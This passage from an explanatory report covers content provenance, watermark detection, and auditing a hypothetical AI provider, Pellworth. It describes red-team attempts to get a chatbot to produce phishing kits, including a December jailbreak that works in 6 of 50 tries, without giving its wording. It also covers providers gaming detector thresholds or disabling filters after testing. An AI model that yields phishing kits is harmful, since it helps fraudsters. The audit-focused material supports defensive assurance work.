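Microsoft's researchers suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest. That would prevent some false accusations, but it would leave a journalist with no answer for many marked pictures that have passed through social media. Showing her the recovered manifest with a warning that the picture has changed since signing seems more useful, if she has the training to interpret it. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its preference for signed manifests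 is unsurprising, but the argument about hashes still holds.

### Combining the evidence in court

A court may need to weigh several imperfect signals together. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose a way to do this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more likely a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If Λ is the ratio and P the probability before the test, the probability afterwards is

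$$\frac{\Lambda P}{\Lambda P + 1 - P}$$

One proposed default is that a US court should require a likelihood ratio of at least 10 before admitting a file as what its owner says it is, though no court has to follow this. A ratio of 10 raises the probability that the owner is right from 50% to 91%, but from 10% to only 53%. Evidence strong enough to be admitted may therefore be far too weak to decide a case.

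They combine three scores between 0 and 1: one for the manifest, one for the watermark, and one for a cryptographic proof that an authorised model made the file. Each score s has a weight w, and the combined score is

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 s_1)(1 - w_2 s_2)(1 - w_3 s_3)$$

This rule is seriously flawed because it assumes that the sources are independent and because it can only add support. If a watermark contradicts a valid manifest describing a photograph, the formula does not lower the manifest's contribution.

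The published numbers are also inconsistent. With the weights for domestic courts (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), three perfect scores give a combined score, S, of only 0.748. The paper converts S to a likelihood ratio by dividing it by 1 − S, which gives about 3, so no evidence could reach its threshold of 10. Yet the paper reports that its system meets this threshold against moderately capable attackers.

Their measurements are more useful than the formula. They tested 12,000 generated pictures, recordings and videos with a false-positive target of 0.1%. The combined system detected 92% of them after ordinary processing, 78% after a second model had regenerated the content, and 41% after deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Checking the manifest alone detected none of them after ordinary processing.

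A court could calculate a likelihood ratio from such error rates. Even after a removal attempt, a positive result would be about 410 times more likely for marked content than for unmarked content. A negative result would have a ratio of about 0.6, which would barely change the odds that the content is marked. A positive result can therefore be strong evidence even when the detector misses most marked files. But these figures don't account for forgery, so a lawyer who suspects that someone planted the mark would be right to object to them.

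### Tying a test to the model

Pellworth's red-team report covers version 3.1, but the version number alone doesn't prove which files the testers used or whether customers get the same ones. Someone has to be able to show both for the report to count in an audit.

The simplest link is a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Pellworth can publish the hash without revealing the weights, and an auditor can recompute it from the files on the test server. Large models consist of many files, so a provider can list each file with its hash and sign the list. This signed model manifest is separate from the C2PA manifest on a picture, but the picture's manifest could name the model version to help an auditor find the right list.

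The testers examined more than the weights, so the signed list should also cover the filters, the standing instructions, the tools, the randomness settings and the watermark's configuration. Otherwise Pellworth could switch off a filter after the test and still have a matching hash.

The hashes still don't show that Pellworth ran those files during the test or that it runs them for customers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip that keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The provider and the auditor load the model and the test into this area. The hardware then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, with hashes of the weights and the code. The auditor doesn't see the weights, and the provider doesn't see the test questions, which makes cheating harder. Customers can later receive attestations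 with the model's answers to confirm that they are using the audited model.

Hardware attestation suits automated tests best. Pellworth's twenty testers work by hand, but they could also use attestations to check which model was answering them. An attestation doesn't make a weak test any better, though. If Pellworth ran fifty easy prompts, the attestation would confirm only that those prompts had been run.

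Claude is a real example of why names aren't enough. Anthropic added Sonnet 5 to its list of watermarked models between 23 September and 8 November 2026 without changing the model's name, and Desyatirikov could not date the change more closely. A hash of the weights might not have revealed the change either, because this kind of watermark can leave the weights unaltered, but a hash of the full configuration would have.

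### An assurance case for Pellworth

An assurance case is a structured argument, with explicit assumptions, that connects a claim to the evidence for it. It extends the idea of AISI's safety case to claims of any kind.

Pellworth's marking claim for pictures is that every picture version 3.1 made in November left its servers with a manifest and a watermark. The auditor draws 3,000 pictures at random and finds a manifest on all of them. To apply this result to all the pictures, she has to assume that the sample covered the app, the website and the API, and that the servers ran the recorded configuration all month. Even then, up to about 0.1% of the pictures could lack a manifest, so "every" is too strong.

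For the watermark, she also needs the detector's true-positive rate. If it is 98% for pictures taken directly from the server, the detector will miss about 60 of the 3,000 even if Pellworth marked them all.

Each assumption adds some doubt. If the auditor is 95% confident in each of three independent assumptions, she can be only about 86% confident that all three hold.

| Claim | Standard | Test | Who checks | Strongest conclusion | Gap left |
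|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | C2PA 2.4 and the EU code of practice | Random sample of outputs from the servers | A verifier working under ISO/IEC 17029 | At least 99.9% of November's pictures had a manifest, and the detector's results fit full watermarking | What happens to the marks after download |
| Detection | The EU code's measures, with no pass mark | Marked and unmarked files, before and after set edits | A laboratory working under ISO/IEC 17025 | The detector had these two error rates on these files, at this threshold | Untested edits, forgery and other companies' content |
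| Misuse | ISO/IEC 42119-2 for the test process; no standard for the result | 300 attempts by twenty testers | Outside testers with the full log | These testers got no working phishing kit out of version 3.1 in October | Stronger attackers, other harms and later versions |
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Interviews and a sample of records | An accredited certifier | The management system met the standard when the auditor examined it | Whether the chatbot resists misuse and its outputs carry marks |

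The table deliberately has no overall grade, so good marking can't make up for poor resistance to misuse.

Reliable marking is not evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a fraudster gets Pellworth's chatbot to write a long phishing email. The software should watermark the email like any other reply, so it would support the marking claim even though it counts against the misuse claim. If Pellworth would mark 99.9% of its outputs whether or not its model resisted misuse, then in the court proposal's terms that figure has a likelihood ratio of 1, and it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of whether the model resists misuse.

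Likewise, red-teaming doesn't show whether a watermark works. Testers who try to get a phishing kit from a chatbot read its answers and have no reason to look for a watermark, so the marking software could be broken throughout the exercise without affecting the result.

A careful company may well do both marking and red-teaming properly, so good marking might slightly raise a customer's opinion of the company. But in the study of companies' promises to the White House, companies scored far higher on watermarking and provenance than on red-teaming.

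### A model update

Suppose Pellworth replaces version 3.1 with version 3.2 in December. The October exercise doesn't cover the new version. Pellworth could start by replaying the 300 logged attempts, which takes little effort. If one succeeds, version 3.2 has a known weakness. If none does, testers still need to try new ones.

Much of the other evidence can remain valid. Pellworth adds its image watermark to finished pictures, so the detection results for pictures may still hold if the new model's pictures resemble the old model's. The text detection tests need repeating because the new model's writing may be more predictable. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains in force, and the auditor can use the update to check whether Pellworth follows its own release rules.

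Pellworth should decide before an update which changes call for which tests.

| What changes | What Pellworth should test again |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Misuse, text detection and a fresh sample of marks |
| Filters or standing instructions | Misuse |
| Text watermark settings | Text detection and quality, with a shorter misuse test |
| Detector threshold | Both of the detector's error rates |
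| Signing software | A fresh sample of manifests |

Desyatirikov cites research by Verma and colleagues (2025), who found that watermarking can shift a model's alignment, in directions that differ between models. If Pellworth switches on a watermark to comply with the law, it could therefore make its chatbot slightly more willing to help a fraudster, which is why the audit includes a misuse test after a change to the watermark.

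Pictures from version 3.1 will circulate for years after the update. The EU code requires Pellworth to keep a detector for the old marks. Pellworth also has to keep the old watermark keys and the stored manifests, or its evidence about those pictures will become useless.

### A detector with an undisclosed threshold

Next, suppose Pellworth lets the auditor use its image detector but won't reveal the threshold, and the detector returns only yes or no. She can still measure both error rates by submitting files she knows are marked or unmarked, but she can't tell whether Pellworth changes the threshold between tests.

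At a strict threshold, the detector might find 94% of marked pictures and wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. At a looser threshold, it might find 98% and wrongly flag 3%. If Pellworth used the looser threshold for the marked pictures and the strict one for the unmarked pictures, it could report 98% detection with 0.1% false positives. Both numbers would come from real tests, but the detector would not achieve both at any single threshold.

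The auditor can guard against this by mixing marked and unmarked files in one batch, in random order. The result then holds, but only for the day of the test. For it to hold longer, Pellworth would have to include the threshold in its signed configuration, or at least give the detector a new identifier whenever the threshold changes. The EU code already requires signed detection results to name the detector, so a newspaper could check whether its result came from the version the laboratory tested.

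In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no provider of a deployed text watermark that had disclosed how it calibrated its detector. OpenAI and Mistral have since published detection rates, which is an improvement, but outsiders still can't confirm that the threshold in use today is the one the companies tested. Nemecek and colleagues also found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited. The detection claim in Pellworth's case should exclude such text until someone has tested the detector on it.

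### A red-team finding left unrepaired

Finally, suppose Pellworth has kept version 3.1 in service, and in December a tester finds a new wording that produces a working phishing kit in 6 of 50 attempts. Pellworth knows about the fault and leaves it in place.

The October claim is still literally true, since those twenty testers did fail in those 300 attempts. But customers can no longer reasonably infer from it that an amateur would have trouble getting a phishing kit. At a success rate of 12%, a fraudster who knows the wording and tries it ten times has a 72% chance of getting a kit.

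People who write assurance cases call such a finding a defeater because it means the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. The marking and detection claims are unaffected. The management claim depends on whether Pellworth broke its own rules or a director accepted the risk knowing the facts. A director's acceptance can't restore support for the misuse claim, so Pellworth has to withdraw that claim or publish the December finding next to it, leaving out the wording that makes the attack work.

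If Pellworth later blocks the attack with a new filter, the signed configuration changes, and the October result no longer applies to the product on sale. Pellworth would need a full retest before making the misuse claim again.
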